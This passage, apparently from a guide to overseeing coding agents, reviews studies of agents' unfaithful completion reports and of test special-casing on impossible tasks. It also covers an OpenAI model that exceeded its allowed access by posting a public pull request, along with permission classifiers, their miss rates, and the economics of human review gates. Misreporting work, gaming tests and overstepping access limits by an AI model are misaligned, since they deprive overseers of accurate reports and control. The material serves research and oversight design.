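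Agents corrected themselves in only 2.99% of the 1,504 episodes that had a visible resolution. This figure was bound to be low because the study included only episodes in which a developer had objected. The study therefore also omits false reports that nobody noticed.

### What a random sample of reports contains

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled reports whether or not anyone had complained about them. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used, and obtained 435 usable reports. One researcher labeled the claims in each report by comparing them with the earlier conversation and the recorded commands, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but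 the lack of a test wasn't enough by itself.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. A report counts even if its only error is a wrong number in an account of finished work, so 37.24% is not the rate of false completion.

To find out which kinds of claims agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the error. They classified 339 disputed claims from these cases, some in more than one category.

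| Kind of claim | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items when there are ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent names a cause that its tests didn't isolate |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a healthy deployment, but the health check covered an older version |

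One case of overstated success closely resembles the payments example. An agent was working on a migration that had to give tables the same indexes whether the software had newly created, rebuilt or recovered them. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a composite key (one made of several columns), the code returned early and skipped the step that ensured the indexes, so a table with the right key but no indexes would have stayed without them. As with the agents that passed 222 tests without building a usable library, the tests were real but didn't cover the whole request.

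After a user challenged a report, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. These times include the agent's responses and tool runs but not the time users spent reading and thinking between messages, so they don't measure human labour.

Multiplying the 12.71 minutes by the 37.24% would also not give the average follow-up time per report, because the time comes only from cases that a user noticed and the agent admitted, while the percentage comes from a random sample. An unfaithful claim that nobody notices takes no follow-up time, but it may later cause damage that takes days to repair.

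Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each with the records from before the report. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample, alongside a baseline in which the same model received only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
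| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Overall score (macro-F1) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The overall score is the average of two scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims, each of which combines precision and recall. Some of the false alarms occurred because the detector was too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

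Such a detector could show the payments lead which sentences of a report to check first. It can't replace the full-size trial, because it only compares the report with records that already exist. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, which would inflate its score.

### What agents report after they fail

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked only at failed tasks. Its main data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers and a program checks whether the system ends in the correct state. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

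In 616 of the failed runs (36%), the agent's last message claimed success. In another 753 (44%), it acknowledged that it hadn't finished, and the remaining messages were unclear. False claims of success occurred in only about 6% of all runs, because the agents completed most tasks. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, often after reasoning about why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

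Advani sorted the messages by their wording, and 91.5% of the labels matched a manual check of 200 messages. The honest group includes messages that only ask "shall I proceed?" as well as honest reports of being blocked.

The share of failures that involved false claims also varied by type of task. It was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Outside checks may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain with such checks. It had just 15 false claims and differed from the other two domains in other ways, so Advani doesn't treat the checking as a proven cause.

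In a setting closer to software work, *AgentSWE* checked the final reports that coding agents wrote after building or improving other agents against the files, actions and feedback from the same runs.

| What the final report says | Reports | Contradicted by the agent's own records |
|---|---|---|
| The work is complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work is partly complete or has failed | 21 | 0 |

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output on both sample cases. The agent had never run that version, so the claim could at best have been true of earlier code. In another, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, the evaluator had told it that no citations matched and had scored both sample cases 5 out of 100.

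The other 31 claims of completion could still have been false, because the researchers counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it. A later failure on hidden test cases didn't count. The agents built from scratch averaged 11 points out of 100 on those cases.

The records contradicted none of the 21 admissions of failure in the table, but the true rate of contradiction could still be as high as about 13%. Agents usually claim less when they admit failure than when they announce success, so there is less for the records to contradict. A team can reasonably trust "I couldn't finish" more than "done", but it should still check the agent's reasons.

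### Impossible tasks and one added sentence

After the pilot, Ghosh tested current commercial models on a public benchmark, Impossible-LiveCodeBench. Each programming task has versions whose tests conflict with the written description or with each other. No honest solution can pass those tests, so every pass is cheating, and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), each time by writing code that recognises the faulty test's input, or bends a rule to fit it, and returns the test's expected answer (special-casing). All 39 passes came from the 90 tasks in which one expected answer was wrong. The model never passed when two tests required different answers for the same input, because no special case could satisfy both. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 impossible tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120, so cheating didn't consistently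 rise or fall with model strength.

Ghosh then repeated 60 of the tasks with one sentence added to Sonnet's instructions.

| Added sentence | Tasks passed by cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

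The most effective sentence doesn't mention an observer, which suggests that the prospect of getting caught isn't the whole explanation. Sonnet may have needed only a reminder of what the user wanted. The added sentences didn't make it noticeably worse at tasks that could be solved. It succeeded on 28 or 29 of 30 with each sentence and 29 without any, although a sample of 30 would reveal only a large decline.

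Some runs without a cheat ended because they used up their 30 turns, not because the agent honestly reported being blocked. The results therefore show that a sentence can reduce dishonest passes, but not that it leads the agent to explain why it couldn't finish.

Ghosh also studied whether the models admitted to cheating. A run ended as soon as a submission passed the tests, so the models didn't normally write a final report. In the 52 runs where Sonnet or Opus cheated, neither model mentioned the special case in any visible text along the way. Mostly they had written no text at all, so this was silence and not a false statement. Ghosh then asked the models for a final report covering what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 cheats, including three by Haiku, came with a clear admission. Sonnet wrote of one solution, "It is a fit to the data, not something the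 docstring says." (A docstring is the description at the top of a function.)

Other researchers need to confirm these results. Ghosh is the sole author, works at Cygnux Labs, and spent about $318 on access to the models. The main studies use models from one company and one benchmark of short, single-function problems. Ghosh set the plans for these studies in advance and published the code, which makes selective reporting less likely. The request for a report also invited disclosure, so an agent writing for a manager who is waiting for a release might reveal less.

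### What makes an honest block likelier

The easiest measure is to tell the agent that it may stop. In Ghosh's pilot, the model could always submit "not done", but under the original instructions it did so in only 3 of 12 runs with an impossible task. Ghosh then banned changes to the tests and added the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so". The model submitted "not done" in all of the next 12 runs. When Ghosh removed the sentence, this fell to 8 of 12. In half of those last 12 runs, Ghosh also warned the model that "not done" would block a release, but it submitted "done" equally often with and without the warning. With so few runs and such a small model, chance could explain some of these differences.

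The software around the model also affects whether it reports failure. Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents record a status of "success" or "fail" when they finish a task. Four models from 2024 or earlier ran in four agent designs. In two designs, the agents recorded 2,602 successes and no failures, whatever the real result. In the other two, the same models recorded 454 failures, but they still recorded "success" for 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status. Before a team relies on an agent's status messages, it should give the agent an impossible task and check whether the agent reports "blocked".

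Requiring a final report helps if the report has to cover the right things. In the payments example, the agent could be required to list which criteria have evidence, which don't, and where the change departs from the request. Someone also has to read the report before the change is merged. If the system merges the change as soon as the tests pass and files the report afterwards, even a full admission of unfinished work comes too late to stop the merge.

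The team should also avoid rewarding agents just for saying they have finished. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may favour confident claims of completion because honesty is harder to measure than whether tests pass. Advani found that five AI judges, all older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated failed runs more favourably when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. Training that relied on these judges would have rewarded agents for false claims.

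Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the work and the report separately. An evaluator could write three reports from the same work records: one accurate, one exaggerated, and one so cautious that it hides real progress. The work should get the same score each time, but the accurate report should score highest for honesty. The overcautious report is needed because an agent that loses points only for false claims can keep its score by saying very little. Nobody has yet shown that training on such scores makes agents more honest without making them less productive.

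A payments company can create a similar incentive with its own software, even though it doesn't train the model. Suppose an agent can't complete a task and falsely claims success in 5% of its attempts. A script that runs the agent up to ten times, until it reports "done", would end with a false completion about 40% of the time. The script should therefore accept a report that the agent is blocked as a valid ending, and run the agent again only after somebody has supplied what was missing. Managers should also count an honest report of a block as correctly handled work in their statistics.

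### What a good block report contains

"I couldn't finish because of environment limitations" is honest but not much use, because someone has to investigate before anyone can help. A good block report states the unmet criterion, what the agent tried, which evidence is missing, and who can supply it. For the payments index, it could read:

> I'm blocked at commit `7be03d1`. I can't show that the service records every payment within one second while the index builds. The normal tests passed at 11:05, but they ran on a database with a few hundred rows, which is too small to show a delay. I need a payment log from a trial on the full-size copy. I'm not allowed to connect to that copy, but a database engineer can run the trial. Three other criteria must also be tested on it: lookup time, the state of the index afterwards, and recovery from a failed build. The pull request is open and I have stopped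 work.

The report names its commit, keeps the normal test result because it is still useful, and states what that result doesn't prove. Yang and colleagues suggest the same approach for an agent that had tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real application. The agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Their improved version of the agent's message keeps the test result and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

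The agent should also separate what it observed from what it suspects. If the test database refuses a connection, the agent should quote the error message in its report rather than say the server is down, because the cause might be an expired password. Otherwise an engineer could spend the morning troubleshooting a server that works. If two criteria conflict, the agent should ask the decision owner to choose between them instead of asking for more evidence.

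The report should also link to the platform's record of the test run. The gate can then send the report to the database engineer without involving the payments lead.

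## What a truthful block costs, what a false completion costs, and when a human gate pays

The agent's block report on the payments index is accurate, but a database engineer still has to spend forty minutes on the trial, and support staff wait longer for faster lookups. If the agent had reported "done" and nobody had checked, the company might have saved those forty minutes or lost several minutes of payments. Comparing these outcomes, even roughly, helps a team decide how sure an agent should be before it reports success and which changes are worth a person's time.

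### What each report costs

| Report | Cost | In the payments example | Can a team measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Waiting | Support staff carry on with slow lookups | Yes, from the platform's timestamps |
| Block | A person's attention | An engineer reads the report and runs the trial | Partly, since platforms don't record reading time |
| Block | Lost context | The engineer who requested the index has moved on and must pick up the thread | Hardly |
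| Block | Needless stops | The agent stops although the migration meets every criterion | Yes, if somebody checks a sample of blocks |
| False completion | Rework | An engineer finds the fault, and the agent rewrites the migration | Partly |
| False completion | Damage | Payments stop during the build | Yes, once somebody traces the outage to the change |
| False completion | Later work built on it | A colleague adds a page that relies on the fast lookup | Hardly |
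| False completion | Lost trust | The payments lead rechecks everything the agent submits | Hardly |

Published measurements cover only parts of this list. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study in which pull requests' time in the queue more than tripled as reviewers saw more AI-written ones. On rework, Yang and colleagues found that a disputed report typically took under six minutes to sort out, but they couldn't count the faults that nobody disputed. Neither figure is in money, so a team has to supply its own prices.

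Blocks and false completions also harm different people. The engineer who wants the index feels the effects of a block the same afternoon, while a false completion may cause trouble weeks later for an on-call colleague who had no part in the change. A team that judges agents by requester satisfaction will therefore tend to overestimate the harm of blocks.

### When "done" is the cheaper report

Suppose the agent has written the migration and must report either "done" or "blocked". Let $q$ be the probability that the work is complete. Let $F$ be the extra cost of a false completion compared with an honest block, and let $B$ be the cost of a needless block, where the agent reports "blocked" although the work is complete. A correct report adds no cost.

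If the agent reports "done", it is wrong with probability $1-q$, so the expected cost is $(1-q)F$. If it reports a block, the stop is needless with probability $q$, so the expected cost is $qB$. "Done" is cheaper when

$$(1-q)F < qB$$

Adding $qF$ to both sides gives $F < q(F+B)$, and therefore

$$q > \frac{F}{F+B}$$

If a false completion costs nine times as much as a needless block, the threshold is $9/(9+1)$, or 0.9. With made-up prices of $900 and $100, the expected costs are:

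| Probability that the work is complete | Cost of "done" | Cost of "blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $450 | $50 |
| 0.8 | $180 | $80 |
| 0.9 | $90 | $90 |
| 0.95 | $45 | $95 |

An agent that is 80% sure it has finished is probably right, but reporting "done" still carries more expected harm than reporting a block. The confidence it needs to report "done" falls to 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and rises to 0.99 if a false completion is 99 times as harmful as a false block.

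C. K. Chow published a version of this idea in 1970, as a reject rule for pattern-recognition systems such as machines that read printed characters. The machine declines to classify a character when its best guess isn't probable enough, and the cutoff depends on the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error. Chow's version assigns a cost to every rejection, including the justified ones. Applied to agents, that would give "done" the lower expected cost when $q > 1 - B/F$, a threshold of about 0.89 with the same values of $B$ and $F$. The choice between the two versions therefore hardly matters when false completions have a high cost.

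If false claims carry no penalty, $F$ is zero and the threshold falls to $0/(0+B)$, which is also zero. Suppose a benchmark awards one point for completed work and nothing for any other result. Reporting "done" earns $q$ points on average and reporting a block earns none, so "done" scores higher even when the chance of success is 1%. If the benchmark also deducts $k$ points for each false claim, "done" earns $q - k(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only when $q > k/(1+k)$. A deduction of nine points restores the threshold of 0.9. Training agents on the benchmark without the deduction, or using it to choose a product, selects for confident reports.

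An agent can't simply apply the threshold to its own estimate of $q$, because Cuadron and Gupta found that models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time. The payments team therefore requires a passing record on each criterion, and an agent without a trial result has to report a block even if it is 95% sure. The formula is more useful to the people who write the criteria, who can accept weaker evidence when a false completion would do little harm.

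Gathering more evidence is often better than making either report. At $q = 0.9$, both reports have an expected cost of $90, so a conclusive test that costs less than $90 is worth running first. At $q = 0.99$, "done" has an expected cost of $9, so a $50 test is not worth running. An agent that can run the missing test itself in two minutes should nearly always do so before it stops.

### When a review pays for itself

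The payments lead's review costs money whether or not she finds anything. It pays when the loss it prevents is, on average, larger than its cost:

$$p \times r \times L > c + d$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a change still has a serious defect after the automated checks, $r$ is the share of such defects that the reviewer catches, and $L$ is the loss if one gets through. The cost of the reviewer's time is $c$, and the cost of the delay is $d$.

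The figures in these two cases are illustrative, not measured.

| | Migration on the payments table | Edit to a help page |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect ($p$) | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Share the reviewer catches ($r$) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss if it gets through ($L$) | $20,000 | $500 |
| Loss that review prevents on average | $1,200 | $6 |
| Cost of review and delay ($c+d$) | $250 | $250 |

Reviewing the migration prevents losses worth almost five times the cost of the review. Reviewing the help page loses $244 each time, and it would still lose money if the reviewer needed only a few minutes and the whole process cost $10.

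The migration result is less certain than it looks because it assumes a reviewer who catches 60% of defects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. With $r$ at 0.136, reviewing the migration would prevent $272 in losses, barely more than the review costs. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time, and at that rate review would prevent only $100.

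Those testers were clicking through prompts in a test environment, so the payments lead should do much better when she studies a migration to a database she is responsible for. But the study suggests that $r$ falls as the number of decisions rises. If the company also sends her every help page, it loses $244 on each and probably makes her worse at catching faults in migrations. The help pages also lengthen her queue, which raises $d$ for everything else in it.

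Better evidence can also reduce the value of review. Suppose the full-size trial catches most bad migrations and cuts $p$ from 0.1 to 0.02. The lead's review then prevents $240 in expected losses, slightly less than it costs. A script could check the payment log, leaving the lead to review only the risks that the trial can't cover, such as free disk space or a planned server move. If that takes her five minutes instead of fifteen, her review may be worth its cost again.

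A team should also avoid crediting human reviewers with catching commands that an automated check already blocks. In Anthropic's study, an automated classifier refused 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, their $r$ would have been about 5%, not 13.6%.

### Unknown probabilities and losses that nobody can undo

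Most teams don't know $p$. They can start from their own incident records, though an overall average may mislead them. In *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write at least 82.6% of new code. Incidents, it says, rose roughly in proportion to the number of changes, which would mean that the chance of an incident per change stayed about the same while the total number of incidents grew. That average can't show whether migrations became riskier while text edits became safer.

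It is often easier to find the value of $p$ below which review costs more than it saves. For the migration, that value is $250/(0.6 \times 20{,}000)$, or about 2.1%, so the team only needs to judge whether its migrations are safer than that. Thirty in a row without a serious fault aren't enough evidence, because the true rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 2.1% with the same confidence, the team would need about 140 in a row without a serious fault, which would take more than a year at ten migrations a month.

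Rare disasters are harder still to judge from experience. Suppose one in 500 migrations that delete a column destroys data the company needs, at a cost of $2 million. Review prevents an average loss of $0.002 \times 0.6 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = \$2{,}400$ per migration, so it easily pays for itself. Yet the team has an 82% chance of completing 100 such migrations without a disaster, and by then someone will probably have proposed dropping the review as a formality.

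The average also understates the harm of a loss that the company couldn't survive. A small company might absorb a thousand losses of $2,000 but close after a single loss of $2 million, even though the totals are the same. For changes that could cause such a loss, a fixed rule requiring a person's decision is safer than a calculation based on a guessed probability.

If a team can undo a change quickly, $L$ is smaller and a wrong guess about $p$ matters less. Making a change reversible sometimes takes less work than reviewing it. For example, the team could stop the service from using the payments column, wait a month, and delete the column only if nothing has broken. It would still want a person to approve the deletion, but that person would have a month of evidence from the running system.

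### Which changes always need a person

The Claude Code team at Anthropic sorts its changes in a similar way. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, the team treats human time as its scarce resource and counts both the time people spend on review and the time they spend repairing bad code, so both sides of the inequality are measured in human time.

A classifier assigns each change to one of the team's risk tiers, which require between zero and two human approvals. The lowest tier includes internal features and additions that the team can switch off, while changes to sensitive parts such as the automatic updater need one approval. Another classifier can send a change to a person even when its tier doesn't require approval, and changes to some parts of the code always go to a person.

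The team tracks how many approvals and comments each pull request takes and how long it waits for people. The team also tracks the rates of reversals and incidents, because if those rise, it has only moved the human work from review to repair. After an incident, the team asks which layer of checks should have caught the fault. A payments company should give incidents more weight than reversals, because the reversal rate misses temporary outages.

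For the payments repository, a policy could look like this.

| Change | Does a person decide? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or rewriting payment data | Always, after a rehearsed restore | The team may not be able to rebuild the data |
| Branch rules, required checks, code owners, the approval policy | Always | One fault weakens the check on every later change |
| Code that sends money or opens customer data | Always | Nobody can recall a leaked record, and a wrong payment may be gone |
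| Adding an index to a large table | Yes, until the record justifies less | A fault is expensive, but the trial catches most of them |
| A product feature with an off switch | One reviewer, or a reviewing agent for minor features | The team can turn it off within minutes |
| Help pages and internal wording | No | Review costs more than the likely fault |

The table sorts changes by their possible effect. Line count would be a poor guide, since the dangerous version of the index migration is one word shorter than the safe one. When a pull request fits two rows, the stricter row should apply. Otherwise an agent could get a change to the branch rules into the main branch by bundling it with a spelling correction.

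### Withdrawing authority midway

An agent's write permission can stop being justified between the approval and the merge, or partway through a longer task. Four events should revoke it automatically.

| Event | What the agent loses | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| A new commit changes the revision | The grant for the old revision | Evidence and a new grant for the new revision |
| The agent works outside the agreed scope | The grant, and permission to continue the task | The agent removes the extra work, or the decision owner accepts a wider scope |
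| A required check fails or doesn't run | The grant | A pass on the head revision, with an explanation if the same revision failed before |
| An incident may involve the agent's changes | Every open grant for that kind of change | A known cause, a new check that would have caught it, and a person's decision |

The gate can detect a new commit or a failed check by itself, but it needs a record of the scope to detect work outside it. *Claim Plane* (2026), a design for coordinating parallel agents, has each agent declare its starting commit, the resources it will touch, its dependencies and its planned operations before it writes any code. For the index, the declaration would name one new migration file and the payments table. If the agent then edits a test, a script can detect the mismatch without judging whether the edit was sensible.

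An incident calls for a wider response because the team doesn't yet know what went wrong. If payments stop an hour after the agent's merge, the cause may be a network fault, but it may also be a mistake that the other pending migrations share. Holding them for an afternoon does little harm. The reporting rule gives a rough guide here too. If letting a bad change through does nine times as much harm as a needless hold, the team should suspend the grants whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that they are unsafe.

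Suspending merges isn't always enough when an agent has begun to act outside its task, because the agent may also hold a token that can push to working branches and start test runs. The team should revoke that token too, and keep the session's records so that somebody can find out what happened.

### How OpenAI paused a model and restored access

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a withdrawal of this kind, involving an OpenAI general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

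One of those actions was a pull request to a public code repository. OpenAI staff had told the model to work on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results as pull requests on GitHub, although OpenAI had restricted its outside access. The company quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in their own submissions. An agent that can only propose changes can therefore still disclose information that closing the pull request won't take back.

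Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it. The user then examines the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

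OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

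OpenAI gives no counts for the replays and graded the severity of the misses itself. The model's behaviour also varied between runs, so a clean replay doesn't prove that the new safeguards stopped the original failure. The sequence is still sensible for a payments team to copy after an incident: stop, turn the failure into a test, add a control, replay, and reopen on a small scale.

Earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met the same restrictions, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about its successor, even if the team has changed nothing else.

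### What record should widen authority

A team that wants to relax the rule for one kind of change needs a record of that kind of change. Two hundred safe edits to help pages don't show that an agent can handle migrations safely. The record should come from external evidence, such as trial results and incident logs, and should name the model and version of the agent software. Somebody should also examine a sample of the accepted changes closely, because the record won't include faults that nobody looked for. After a major upgrade, the team can return to the stricter rule for a while.

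A team can widen an agent's authority in steps. The payments team might start by granting permission separately for each migration that only adds an index. It could then have a script or a reviewing agent record the decision it would have made on each one. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic advises much the same before a team requires Claude Ship's approval. If the recorded decisions prove sound over enough migrations, the lead could issue a one-month standing permission for index migrations that have a complete set of passing records and affect only tables below a certain size. That permission should be as easy to withdraw as a single grant.

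The number of clean changes required should depend on the possible loss. The help page needs almost no record, because reviewing it wouldn't be worthwhile even if half the edits were faulty. The index migration needs about 140 clean changes on the illustrative figures, or fewer if the team first makes failures less damaging. For deleting payment data, no company could realistically collect a long enough record.

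### Letting a classifier decide when to ask

Software could make some of these decisions and interrupt a person only when an action looks risky. Claude Code's auto mode is one such system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a remedy for users approving actions out of habit. An AI model, called a classifier, lets routine actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. It has been the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans since August 2026.

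A classifier of this kind can be wrong in the same two ways as an agent's report. It can stop a safe action or let a harmful one through. A summary on the website gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's own error rates for the classifier's two stages, a quick filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions stopped, in 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
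| Harmful actions missed, in 52 real cases where the agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower check removes most of the needless stops but lets more harmful actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the two-stage version is better unless missing one harmful action is worse than about 780 needless stops. If one in 100 is harmful, that threshold falls to about 77. The trade is probably good for ordinary work in a developer's own copy of the code, but probably not for commands that can reach the payments database. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

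An independent test produced much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear aim but often unclear targets, such as cleaning up old branches when some belonged to colleagues. Each request had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch. Another AI model compared 253 actions with those lists, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

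| | All 253 actions | The 160 that the classifier evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions allowed | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Safe actions stopped | 19.8% | 31.9% |

With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when it had no permission checks at all.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured occasional overreach in ordinary work, whereas their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and dates from April, before Anthropic reported further improvements. In a later exercise with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In Ji and colleagues' test, more explicit wording brought no clear improvement. The share of unsafe actions allowed ranged from 53% for cancelling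 jobs to 93% for deleting old stored files, so a team's own rate may depend heavily on the kind of work it gives the agent.

In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, more than six times the share caught by testers clicking through prompts. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which gives some idea of how much constant interruptions slow work, although keen users may have been the first to adopt it.

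None of these results compares a classifier with a careful review of a finished change. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. People therefore seem to judge a few substantial decisions much more carefully than a stream of small ones. That favours using a classifier to check individual commands and a person to review the merge. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A classifier that checks commands also can't determine whether the index will delay payments, because that depends on the size of the table, which isn't in its input.

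### Moving the gate from merge to deployment

A team could instead let agents merge freely and require human approval before deployment, because faulty code on the main branch doesn't reach customers until it's deployed.

Anthropic has moved part of its checking in this direction. Its October 2026 post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* explains how it replaced Git in its main shared repository with its own system, Scion. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, daily merges rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. A merge queue usually protects the main branch by testing each change against the latest version, then letting changes in one at a time. With thousands of changes arriving in parallel, Anthropic found that locking the whole repository for each one no longer worked. It now concentrates on automated tests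 between merge and deployment, and Claude quickly repairs the resulting conflicts.

These are automated tests, so the post doesn't describe a person deciding at deployment. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes the team that built Scion as saying it still reviewed every change to the system, but for intent rather than line by line. The team's engineers often had to tell Claude "no", for example when it broke one of the system's basic constraints.

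A human gate at deployment would have advantages for a payments team. The lead could decide once per release instead of once per change, and a change waiting for her decision wouldn't hold up colleagues who need the code. The evidence could also come from the exact version that will run in production, with all the other changes included, which would reveal a renamed column that breaks the index migration.

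Reviewing a whole release at once would make the decision harder. If a release contains 40 changes and each has a 2% chance of a serious defect, the release has a 55% chance of containing at least one. If the lead caught every serious defect, she would have to refuse more than half of all releases, and each refusal would delay up to 39 sound changes while somebody removed the bad one. By then, other agents might have built on the defective change. She would also have to read far more at once, so her $r$ would probably fall.

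Some changes take effect as soon as they reach the main branch, so a gate at deployment comes too late for them. For example, GitHub reads the list of code owners from that branch, and a new test script applies to later pull requests without any deployment. At companies where a merge starts deployment automatically, the team would first have to separate the two steps, and then make sure the deployment gate checks for approval of the exact version it is about to install.

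Outside standards may allow the move. Kosli's *Code Review*, a compliance software vendor's guide, summarises a control in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, as requiring review and approval of changes before implementation. A company could argue that implementation means deployment, but it should settle that with its auditor before agents merge on their own.

The payments team could require human approval at release for some changes and at the merge for others. Agents could merge product features that have an off switch once the automated checks pass, and a person would decide when to turn them on for customers. Migrations and changes to the gate's own files would still need human approval before merging. The index would therefore need the lead's grant before it entered the main branch, and the deployment system would run the migration only if the version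 it was about to install contained the exact file she had approved.
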